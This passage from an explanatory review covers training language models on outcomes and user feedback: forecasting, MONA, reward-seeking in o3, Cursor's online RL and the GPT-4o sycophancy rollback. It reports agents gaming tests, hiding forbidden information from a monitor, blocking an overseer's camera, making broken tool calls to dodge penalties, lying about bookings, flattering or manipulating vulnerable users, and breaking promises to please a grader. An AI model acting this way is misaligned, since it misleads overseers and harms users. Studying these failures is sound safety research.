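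*Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (Thinking Machines, 2026) reports a similar gain with a larger model. Mantic, a forecasting company, trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 resolved questions. The model's score on Metaculus questions rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always forecasting 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. That put it level with the best general models it was compared with. Without Mantic's research summaries and forecasting tools, training added only 3 points instead of 7.

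### When a good score trains badly

A proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee honest probabilities, because the training algorithm can distort them. GRPO, a common algorithm, has the model answer each question several times and rewards the answers that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides each answer's difference from that average by the spread of the group's scores, so a disastrous forecast may count no more than a slightly poor one. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues found that this version put 39% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, including forecasts of 0% for events that were merely unlikely. Without the division, the share was 8%, but the model sometimes wrote gibberish or switched between English and Chinese, so they had to add penalties for such text.

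*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) also warns that forecasts can drift towards 0% or 100% when training goes on too long, and treats this as a likely sign that the model has stopped searching and reasoning properly.

The score can also make a model too cautious. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion weights on about 52,000 questions drawn from news reports, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. The model gave an answer and its confidence in it, q. They adapted the Brier score so that a correct answer scored 1 − (1 − q)², a wrong one scored −q², and an answer with zero confidence scored 0 either way.

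On a hard question where the best guess has a 5% chance of being right, an honest guess earns 0.0025 points on average. The model trained on this score alone answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. When the researchers added one point for every correct answer, the same guess earned about 0.05, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to 4%. Combining the two rewards worked best, because rewarding only correct answers produced badly overconfident forecasts. The model trained on the combination also gave more accurate confidence levels on science and general-knowledge tests unrelated to forecasting.

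Their questions needed careful filtering because over 40% of those selected contained the answer. According to *Curating the Future*, a later version of the paper, training on the unfiltered questions made the model worse. A bank that trains a model on old refund files has to watch for the same problem, since a note such as "reopened after merchant's apology" gives away the result.

### Learning to look for evidence

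In the studies above, software collected the news before the model saw the question, so the model could learn to weigh evidence but not to find it. The refund agent failed to find evidence when it left the attachment unopened. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model both to find evidence and to weigh it. The model searched an archive of news, read articles and gave a forecast at several dates before each event, and training scored every forecast against the same final result.

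After training on 1,028 events, the model's Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626 on one benchmark and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. These scores are higher than in the other studies because many questions had more than two options and the score adds up the errors for every option. On the first benchmark, giving every option the same probability would score 0.771. Forecasting each event at a single date gave a smaller improvement there, to 0.668.

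To separate the model's search skill from its use of the articles, the researchers saved those it had found before and after training and gave both sets to other models. These models all did better with the later set, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. Given the same articles, the trained model beat its original version by about 0.06. Outcome feedback therefore improved how the model searched, but most of the gain came from better use of what it read. The smaller gain from searching is perhaps unsurprising, because it is hard to tell from an outcome which of many searches was useful.

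*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to forecast events that had not yet happened. Each evening, its system gave a model 500 questions that would resolve the next day and stored the model's searches and forecasts. About 24 hours later, the system looked up the results, calculated the rewards and updated the model. Over eight days, the forecasts of three small models generally became more accurate and better calibrated.

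The system discarded about 36% of the questions because it couldn't find the result in time. Some of these were about events that had been postponed or cancelled, so a model trained this way may learn too little about delays.

### Can forecasting results be applied to advice?

The forecasting studies show that models can learn from real outcomes, but none of them includes a model trained on immediate ratings for comparison. The direct evidence that outcomes work better than ratings therefore comes mainly from Liang and colleagues' chatbots. Forecasting is also an easier case, because a model's forecast rarely affects the event it predicts. Advice and actions do affect outcomes, so rewarding those outcomes can teach an agent to cheat over several steps.

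The bank could avoid part of this risk by training only the agent's estimate of the probability that the customer is right. The agent would record this estimate before replying, and the bank would later ask merchants about a random sample of disputes, including those it refunded, and calculate the Brier score. Opening the attachment would improve the score, but a warmer refusal wouldn't, because the merchants never read the agent's messages to customers.

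## When does rewarding outcomes teach a model to cheat?

Suppose the bank's refund agent writes a note summarising each dispute, then decides whether to pay. An auditor later reads the note and reverses any decision that doesn't fit what it says, and the bank trains the agent to keep reversals rare. The agent could do that by reading attachments carefully. It could also leave evidence for a refund out of the note, so that the auditor sees no reason to reverse a refusal.

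*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking: an undesired strategy earns a high reward through two or more steps, all of them necessary. Leaving the email out of the note gains the agent nothing unless it then refuses the refund, and the refusal would fail an audit if the note were complete. Single-step reward hacking takes only one bad action that scores well, such as falsely telling a shopper that a television is 8K.

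Multi-step hacking is harder to catch because an early step can weaken the check on a later one. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose rewarding each step for how promising it looks to an overseer (the person or model that gives the score), and never for what it led to.

### Process and outcome supervision

Process supervision grew out of work on mathematics. It scores each step of the working, while outcome supervision scores only the final answer. A model that makes two errors that cancel out gets full marks under outcome supervision but not under process supervision. Uesato and colleagues proposed step-by-step scoring in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), and Lightman and colleagues studied it further in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023).

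Farquhar and colleagues argue that process supervision is not enough to prevent reward hacking. Standard reinforcement learning adds up the scores from all the steps, so an agent still gains from an early step that makes later scores easier to earn. The agent learns a process that looks good and leads to a high final reward, and that process may include a trick the overseer can't see.

### How MONA changes the objective

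In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action aᵢ in state sᵢ that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + expected Σ γ^(j−i) × r(sⱼ, aⱼ), for j from i + 1 to T

The first term is the immediate reward. The sum covers the rewards of all later steps up to the end of the task, T, discounted by γ. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and it replaces the sum with the overseer's opinion:

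rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still carry out long plans, but its foresight comes from the overseer.

Suppose the overseer gives the bank's agent 0.8 for a complete note and 0.7 for a selective one. The later decision earns 0.6 on average after a complete note, because some refusals get reversed, and 1.0 after a selective note. Ordinary training without discounting adds the two rewards, so it favours the selective note, which totals 1.7 against 1.4. MONA favours the complete note because it counts only the overseer's score for the note itself.

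The overseer didn't have to recognise the selective note as a trick, as long as being selective didn't raise the note's own score. If the overseer prefers short notes and gives the selective one 0.9, MONA will train the agent to write it.

Farquhar and colleagues express this difference as a theorem about incentives. They draw a diagram with arrows from each action to the states it affects, and from those states to the rewards. An agent has an incentive to control a state if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that state, to a reward used to train it.

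Under ordinary training, the agent's action affects the present state and, through it, every later state. Each state leads to a reward that counts, so the agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count, so the agent has an incentive to control the present state and those two scores, but no later state or reward.

One of those two scores is the overseer's approval, so the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step. The theorem also covers only the incentives that training creates. A model could still cheat over many steps by accident, or because it already had an aim of its own.

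### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on three artificial tasks that allowed multi-step cheating. In each task, they trained one agent in the ordinary way and another with MONA, and gave both the same step-by-step scores.

**Writing tests, then code.** The agent, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, received a programming problem and wrote ten tests for it, then a program that had to pass them. Another copy of the model scored whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. The program's score was the share of tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length.

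After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write trivial tests. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote one that returned its input unchanged, then wrote the same test ten times using a list that was already in order. The tests were correct, and the program passed them all. Later, the agent settled on repeating one test and writing a program that returned a fixed answer.

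The MONA agent wrote a program that actually sorted the list. It scored lower in training but did better on tests the researchers had withheld. Both agents tried cheating during training, but only the ordinary one learned to rely on it.

The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement in training, which may have affected what it tried. But the cheating is realistic. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), modern agents often write solutions that fit only the automated tests, or tamper with the tests themselves.

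In the loan task, the agent first summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary. A monitor read the summary and penalised any reference to nationality.

The researchers invented the applications so that nationality predicted the "right" decision every time, while comparing income with expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while one that used it could average 1.

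The ordinary agent scored well above 0.4 and rarely triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through the way it presented the other facts. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application and kept the old answer as the correct one. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed at about 0.4.

In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary agent still conveyed nationality indirectly. They think the model avoided the subject even before training. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can find a hidden route to forbidden information through ordinary training, but weaker evidence that a monitor teaches an agent to hide what it is doing.

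**Blocking the camera.** The third task uses a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent should push one box into the hole, and a camera ends the task when it detects this. But the agent can first block the camera with one of the boxes and then push both into the hole.

The agent earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per step. An intended route of 8 steps would earn 1 − 0.08 = 0.92, while blocking the camera and moving both boxes in 25 steps would earn 2 − 0.25 = 1.75. The task stops after 50 steps, so the two-box route earns at least 2 − 0.50 = 1.50 whenever the agent can finish it. The intended route always earns less than 1, so an agent that maximises total reward will block the camera.

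The MONA agent's approval came from a policy that pushes one box into the hole and stops. At 8 steps from the hole, a step in the right direction has a penalty of 0.01 and leads to a position worth 0.93 under that policy, for a total of 0.92. A step that starts moving a box towards the camera might leave 9 steps to go, for a total of −0.01 + 0.91 = 0.90. The agent chooses the first step because the calculation doesn't include the 1.75.

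The researchers also varied how many steps ahead the agent planned in the grid, and cheating became more common as it looked further ahead. When they added random errors to the approval, an agent that looked only one step ahead did the task less reliably, but some intermediate horizon still gave good results without cheating. In another test, they started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA training made it unlearn this, so MONA can remove the trick as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

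These are small demonstrations. The two language tasks had only two steps each, and the researchers built all three tasks to make cheating possible. A fourth task, in which two agents could collude in auctions, was inconclusive because the agents never settled on collusion under either kind of training.

### Simulated outcomes bring the cheating back

If an overseer's predictions are poor, an obvious way to improve them is to simulate what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loans. After the agent wrote a summary, a model that training did not change read it and made the decision. The score for that decision became the approval for the summary, but the agent still looked only one step ahead.

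Since the frozen model never learned, the agent couldn't develop a private code with its own later self. It still learned to cheat, by slanting its summaries so that the frozen model would decide by nationality without being told the nationality. Changing only the nationality again changed the results. The simulation had turned a two-step strategy into one that was rewarded immediately.

This is why Farquhar and colleagues insist that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its real or simulated consequences. They rank ways of producing approval by how much the outcome influences it. In the safest, the overseer imagines finishing the task personally and asks whether the action would help. This limits the agent to plans the overseer could carry out, so the researchers expect it will often be better for the overseer to predict the action's value assuming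 the agent continues the task. In the method most influenced by outcomes, the overseer waits for the real result and rewards that, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

Even a reward based on a forecast made beforehand can track the outcome if the forecaster is too good at predicting the score. Suppose the overseer asks a prediction market how well a loan summary will score. Traders may notice the hidden nationality and correctly bet on a high score, without mentioning that it would come from cheating. The overseer would then reward the summary.

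An overseer could also learn from past cases. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a follow-up on the camera task, builds the approval from two trained models, one that predicts intended behaviour and one that predicts cheating. People would then not have to score every step. But somebody has to identify the cheating in the training examples, and MONA was attractive mainly because it didn't require this.

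### Hindsight simulation against MONA

This experiment is also MONA's direct reply to Liang and colleagues, who train a model on ratings that evaluators give after seeing a simulated outcome. Their method solves the problem of a chatbot raising false hopes to please the customer, which Farquhar and colleagues classify as single-step reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues argue that hindsight feedback fixes this problem but invites multi-step hacking. For future systems that are far more capable than people, they think it is safer to use foresight feedback and deal with single-step hacking by other means. Their main candidate is scalable oversight, a family of methods that help people judge work they couldn't judge unaided.

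Liang and colleagues answer part of this well. Rating a chatbot's answer by how good it looks is close to MONA, and in their shopping experiments this kind of rating trained a chatbot that misled most of its customers. MONA needs a better overseer than one who rates answers this way, and Farquhar and colleagues write that every method of scalable oversight proposed so far works only up to a point.

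The loan experiment also had a faulty measure of success. Its score rewarded decisions that matched nationality, so any method that used the score would encourage discrimination. In the shopping experiments, by contrast, the score depended on whether the product met the customer's requirement, so a chatbot that influenced customers towards suitable products would be behaving as intended.

A third difference is how long the AI keeps acting. In Liang and colleagues' formal model, the AI talks to a person, and then only the person acts. The AI could exploit something it set up earlier in a long conversation, but it can't do so after the conversation ends. An agent that handles a bank's disputes for weeks has many chances to exploit its earlier actions.

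But keeping the chatbot's words away from the simulator doesn't fully solve the problem seen in the loan result. The simulated customer still reads those words and acts on them, just as the frozen model read the summary. If the outcome score has a flaw that the customer's actions can trigger, training will teach the chatbot to persuade the customer to trigger it.

| Training signal | Failures it prevents | Failures it permits | Cost in capability |
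|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward, including outcomes | Few, unless the score is complete | Single-step and multi-step cheating | Lowest, as the agent can find strategies nobody foresaw |
| Hindsight simulation | False hopes that lead to bad choices | Multi-step cheating and use of flaws in the simulation or its score | Depends on how accurate and complete the simulation is |
| MONA | The incentive for multi-step cheating | Flattery and other tricks that fool the overseer in one step | Loses good strategies that the overseer can't recognise |

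MONA's drawback is clearest in the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. A human overseer would have scored the move badly, so an agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it.

An agent trained this way can do more than copy its overseer. If the approval correctly measures how well an expert would do from each position, the agent picks, at every step, the action that would be best if the expert took over next. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent performs at least as well as the expert. If the approval instead measures the value of each position under the best possible policy, the agent finds that policy. Real overseers give neither kind of approval perfectly, so the proofs show what is possible, but agents may do worse in practice.

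Neither team trained the same agent both ways, so it is still unknown which method works better in practice. The choice depends largely on whether the developer trusts the outcome score or the overseer's forecast more. Hindsight has the stronger evidence for short advice with checkable results, because Liang and colleagues tested it with real people. MONA suits long tasks in which the agent can affect the records later used to judge it, as the bank's agent does when it writes the case note.

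### Does training teach models to please the grader?

A model that learns to work out what its grader will reward is a wider problem than one that learns a trick for a single task, because it could cheat on tasks it has never seen. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call working out what the grader will reward "reward-seeking". They measured how it changed while OpenAI trained its o3 model, using versions saved during a run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

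Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that optimises for its grader's approval behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To separate the two, the researchers trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other said that the grader rewarded honesty and that the leadership wanted the task finished. The researchers did not put these claims in the prompt because a model might treat them as false or as part of a test.

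Each copy then promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but its task turned out to require the tool. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was honest mainly when it believed that honesty would score well. In 14 coding tests, its tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose on average during training, though the increase varied by test. Its behavior changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so it had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

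These results come from one training run and don't show that foresight feedback would have done better. MONA's overseer is also a grader, and a model could learn to please it. The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. That was one person's course project, but it is a reason not to assume that all such training has the same effect.

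One possible explanation is that varied training favours working out what the grader wants, which helps on every task, over tricks that fool only one test. In the simple mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to prevail. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it across several models and training set-ups. A trait can spread even if nothing rewards it directly. Suppose half of a model's attempts include reasoning about the grader, and these score 0.7 on average while the others score 0.5. If each attempt influences the next version in proportion to its score, the share that reason about the grader rises to 0.35/0.60, or 58%. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested an equation of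 this kind from evolutionary biology on a model learning to solve maths problems. The reward depended only on correct answers, yet the equation closely predicted how the activity of features inside the model changed.

### Why penalties may not be enough

Developers could keep rewarding outcomes and penalise any cheating they catch. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses when this fails. Suppose success earns 1 point, and breaking a safety rule raises the chance of success from 60% to 90%. If a monitor catches 10% of violations and each one caught loses the model 2 points, breaking the rule earns 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points on average, compared with 0.6 for obeying it. Obeying earns more only if the monitor catches over 15% of violations.

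A better monitor or a larger penalty would fix this example, but training can also teach the agent to avoid detection. If the detection rate fell from 20% to 5%, the agent could come to get more reward from breaking a rule than from obeying it. Baum adds that an agent able to recognise safety training might learn to follow the rules only during that training.

In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) use the monitor differently. When it flags an attempt as cheating, training on that attempt changes only a separate set of weights, which the developers delete at the end. In their experiments, this prevented cheating, including kinds the monitor couldn't detect, while the model still learned the task. They used only small models and simple monitors, so it is too early to know whether the method would work on a model that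 reasons about its grader.

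## What happens when deployed models learn from their users' reactions?

People react to a deployed model all the time. A programmer keeps or deletes the code it wrote, and a customer complains, says thanks, asks again or leaves. A developer can turn these reactions into training data without paying anyone to grade answers, and the data come from real use instead of a simulation. But users often react before they can know whether the output was good. The bank's customer, for example, thanked the agent for a wrong refusal.

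### From a click to a reward

The easiest reactions to use are yes-or-no choices. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simplified version of its reward. The model earns 0.75 when the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the programmer rejects it, and 0 when it shows nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing a suggestion earns on average

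0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best if it makes only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. Training with a more complicated reward of this kind produced a model that made 21% fewer suggestions, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers probably accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to reject.

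Other reactions need more interpretation. A developer can count a complaint as a negative reward and thanks as a positive one, or use the text of a follow-up message to work out what the answer should have been. Silence is harder to interpret, because the user may be satisfied or may have given up.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands for a programmer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company retrains it on users' reactions. Software in the editor records how people respond to the current version. Cursor gathers billions of tokens of these interactions, converts the responses into rewards and adjusts all of the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so users may get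 several versions of Composer a day.

The speed helps because the rewards are then based on the behaviour of the model being trained, or of a very similar one. If the data came from a much older version, training could keep reinforcing a habit after it had stopped being useful.

Cursor ran an A/B test that gave different users different versions of Composer 1.5. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Cursor reported these figures about its own product without giving the number of users or a margin of error. Edits that stay in the code are not always correct, since a programmer may keep code with a security hole for months before anyone notices.

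Composer also learned to game its reward in two ways. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file, so Composer learned to make broken calls when it was likely to fail. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1 and the model has a 30% chance of success. Trying earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while a broken call earns 0 because the example is discarded. Cursor fixed this by treating broken calls as failures.

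In the second case, Composer could avoid a penalty by not editing, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made. It began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward limited how often the model asked them. The share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward.

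Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because people trying to finish their work complain when the model doesn't help. The argument is good when users can see the failure, but weaker for code that looks right but isn't. Cursor noticed even the excessive questions through a statistic it was tracking.

Most users currently respond to a suggested edit within an hour. Cursor expects future agents to work alone for hours, which would make feedback rarer but let users judge a finished result. An agent working that long would also have more opportunity for the multi-step cheating that MONA tries to prevent.

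### When users reward a pleasant tone

Programmers can at least run the code they are given, but in ordinary conversation users may reward an answer mainly for how it makes them feel. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* on Meta's chatbot, whose users can put a heart on a message, though only about 0.1% of messages get one. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict the chance of a heart, then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight this prediction was given alongside scores for helpfulness and safety.

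| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful and said goodbye more often. Users often give a heart at the end of a friendly chat, so messages in the training data that contained "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. The version trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye in several replies in a row, even when the user was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

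The 28% increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The reward model was very good at predicting which chatbots would receive more hearts, with a correlation of 0.95 over ten earlier versions. But it was poor at telling true answers from false ones and tended to mark down justified refusals. Han and colleagues therefore recommend using it only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

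OpenAI's checks did not stop it from releasing a flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. The update also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). It called this an early assessment, so how much the ratings contributed is uncertain.

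The update did well in most checks before release, including OpenAI's standard tests and an A/B test with a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were not looking specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time but had not made a test for it part of the release process. It weighed the testers' concerns against the good results and decided to release the update.

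The A/B test was a weak check on whether the model had learned to win approval by agreeing with people. It measured things like thumbs-up ratings, which the training had just rewarded, so a model with this fault would do well in both the training and the test.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. The company changed the system prompt late that night to limit the harm and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

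Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release even when the A/B results are good. It also promised to give hands-on testers more influence, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and said OpenAI would give long-term satisfaction more weight. That should help when bad advice eventually disappoints the person who followed it, but less when the person never connects the result with the advice or simply enjoys the flattery.

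*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) trained small models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, an assistant tried to book a trip with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the tool's output and gave poor ratings when the assistant admitted the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

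In another setting, the model acted as a therapist. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were easily influenced and rewarded bad advice, it learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful habits, while still advising the others properly. An average over all users would hardly reveal this. Standard tests often found no increase in sycophancy or toxicity.

The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the booking assistant from lying about its success, but the assistant began to talk customers out of booking. The results show that a model can learn to treat a small group of users differently when it has clues about who is rating it. They don't show how common users who reward bad behaviour are, because Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to do so.

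### Learning from the next message

A thumbs-down shows that a user was unhappy, while a follow-up message often explains why. A developer could store the explanation as a written lesson without changing the model's weights. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) instead use such explanations to update the weights.

Their method compares two sets of probabilities from the same model. One gives the chance of each token in the model's answer when the model has seen only the conversation up to that point. The other gives the chance of the same token when the prompt also includes the user's next message. The training signal for each token is

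log [P(token given the conversation and the next message) / P(token given the conversation)]

Tokens with a positive signal become more likely after training, and tokens with a negative signal less likely.

For example, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet, the model replies "YES, water is wet," and the user complains that they wanted only YES or NO. Suppose the model gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 60% when it replied, but gives it 3% once the complaint is in its context. The signal for the comma is log(0.03/0.60), or about −3.0, so training discourages the extra words without discouraging the "YES". The method needs no reward model or separate grader. If the user's next message is about something else, such as "What is 27*4?", the signals are close to zero.

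The researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on 14,000 real conversations that earlier researchers had selected because they contained feedback. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares its answers with reference answers, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score for following precise instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. With a random sample of conversations, the gains shrank to 1.4 and 0.6 points, and the score on hard maths and coding tasks fell from 14.0 to 13.4. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on the hard tasks.

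The method can also adapt a model to one person. After a model had trained on only 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred its answers more than 85% of the time. When the user's preferences reversed, the model adapted to the new ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that a user could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour in the same way, since the method can't distinguish good feedback from bad.

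Other researchers have had less success with follow-up messages. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, asked GPT-4o-mini to rewrite answers that users had criticised, with and without showing it the criticism. They then trained smaller models on the rewritten answers. The table gives scores for one of these models, Vicuna-7B, using conversations from WildChat, a public collection.

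| Training | MT-Bench (short questions) | WildBench (long, detailed requests) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Answers rewritten without the criticism | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| Answers rewritten with the criticism | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the criticism improved results on short questions but worsened them on long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess what users left unsaid may pay less attention to detailed instructions. This doesn't contradict the gains from comparing probabilities, because the training methods and most of the tests were different, but it shows that learning from a user's complaint doesn't always help with other tasks.

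Praise is also flawed feedback, because some users praised the model for answering requests that it should have refused. In the conversations that Liu and colleagues studied, praise was rare, and the requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average.

In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) use a system called SLIFT to try to separate the useful parts of a message from the rest. SLIFT splits each message into single points and sorts them into three groups. A "Fix" is something that any correct answer would need, such as a corrected fact, and it changes the model's default behaviour. A "Spec" is a preference that fits the task but isn't essential, such as an analogy from cooking. Specs train a second component that reads each finished answer and decides whether to request a refinement. A "Null", such as an unrelated request for a poem, gives no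 reliable lesson, so the system ignores it.

With feedback from simulated users, SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's average score on held-out tasks from 49.2 to 55.9, while the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues reached only 49.6. Without examples teaching the second component when to leave an answer alone, another model's score for following instructions fell from 69.7% to 57.6%.

The gains were smaller with real users' feedback, partly because less of it was usable. A model checked whether each piece of feedback was relevant, specific and practical, and whether it helped identify a fault. In the simulated data, 97.0% of tasks had feedback that met all four criteria, compared with 50.4% in the real data. Results from simulated users may therefore make this kind of learning look easier than it is.

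### What happens over months of training

Small errors in reading users' reactions could add up if each day's model learns from the day before. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested this in 127 runs that lasted up to a simulated year. Most used a small version of Qwen3, with 0.6 billion weights, which shopped for simulated users in an online store called WebShop. Each day the model attempted 30 purchases, and the user reacted after each one. A judge chose which attempts were worth learning from, and the model trained on them that night. A daily exam on 50 other purchases scored the model from 0 to 100.

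Kongsilp compared five judges. The first experiment tested four of them, along with a model that never trained.

| Who chose the lessons | Information used | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | The true outcome | 63 |
| Fixed rule | The user's clear praise or complaint, read without error | 42 |
| The model itself | Its own steps and purchase | 27 |
| The model itself | The same, plus the user's words | 23 |
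| Nobody (no training) | – | 14 |

Models that judged their own work at first improved almost as fast as those with the oracle. They reached averages of 55 and 45 by day 7, then lost most of the gain. In the year-long runs, models that judged themselves with the help of the user's words were back at their starting level by day 14 and ended the year at an average of 5. The single run with the oracle ended at 61.

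The fifth judge was a separate model that read the user's request and reaction but never saw the result. It was not trained during the run, so the shopping model couldn't change how the judge assessed it. This worked fairly well while the simulated users reacted plainly. Kongsilp then made them more realistic, and some thanked the assistant for trying and left without complaining.

In one case the model bought nothing, the user thanked it warmly, and the judge gave the attempt full marks. Three of the five runs learned from one to three false accepts like this one on the first night. Their scores dropped to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered. The models in these runs had mostly stopped buying anything.

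A short calculation shows why early errors are so dangerous. Let s be the model's success rate, t the share of successes that the judge accepts, and f the share of failures that it accepts. The share of failures among the lessons is

(1 − s)f / [(1 − s)f + st]

Suppose a model trains on the attempts a judge accepts, and the judge accepts 20% of successes and 4% of failures. If the model succeeds in 60% of its attempts, about 12% of the accepted attempts are failures. If it succeeds in one attempt out of six, half are failures. If training on those attempts then lowers its success rate to 2%, about 91% are failures, even though the judge's acceptance rates haven't changed.

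Kongsilp's next judge first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and scored it only if it was. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, down from 15.8%, but it also recognised fewer real acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. Four of the five runs with this judge scored 53 to 60 on day 14, close to the oracle's 63. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single polite give-up.

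The four successful runs then declined slowly, to between 36 and 44 on day 30 and between 9 and 22 on day 60, even though at most 10% of their lessons were failures. They had only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for the oracle. Kongsilp doesn't know whether having so few lessons caused the decline. Some earlier runs with even fewer lessons kept their gains, but those runs lasted only two weeks. A run in which the oracle supplied two lessons a day would help settle the question.

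The shop's users always knew whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp also tried the judge on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which an agent changes bookings and orders in a database the customer can't see. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent did not do so, but the customer thanked it and said that was all they needed.

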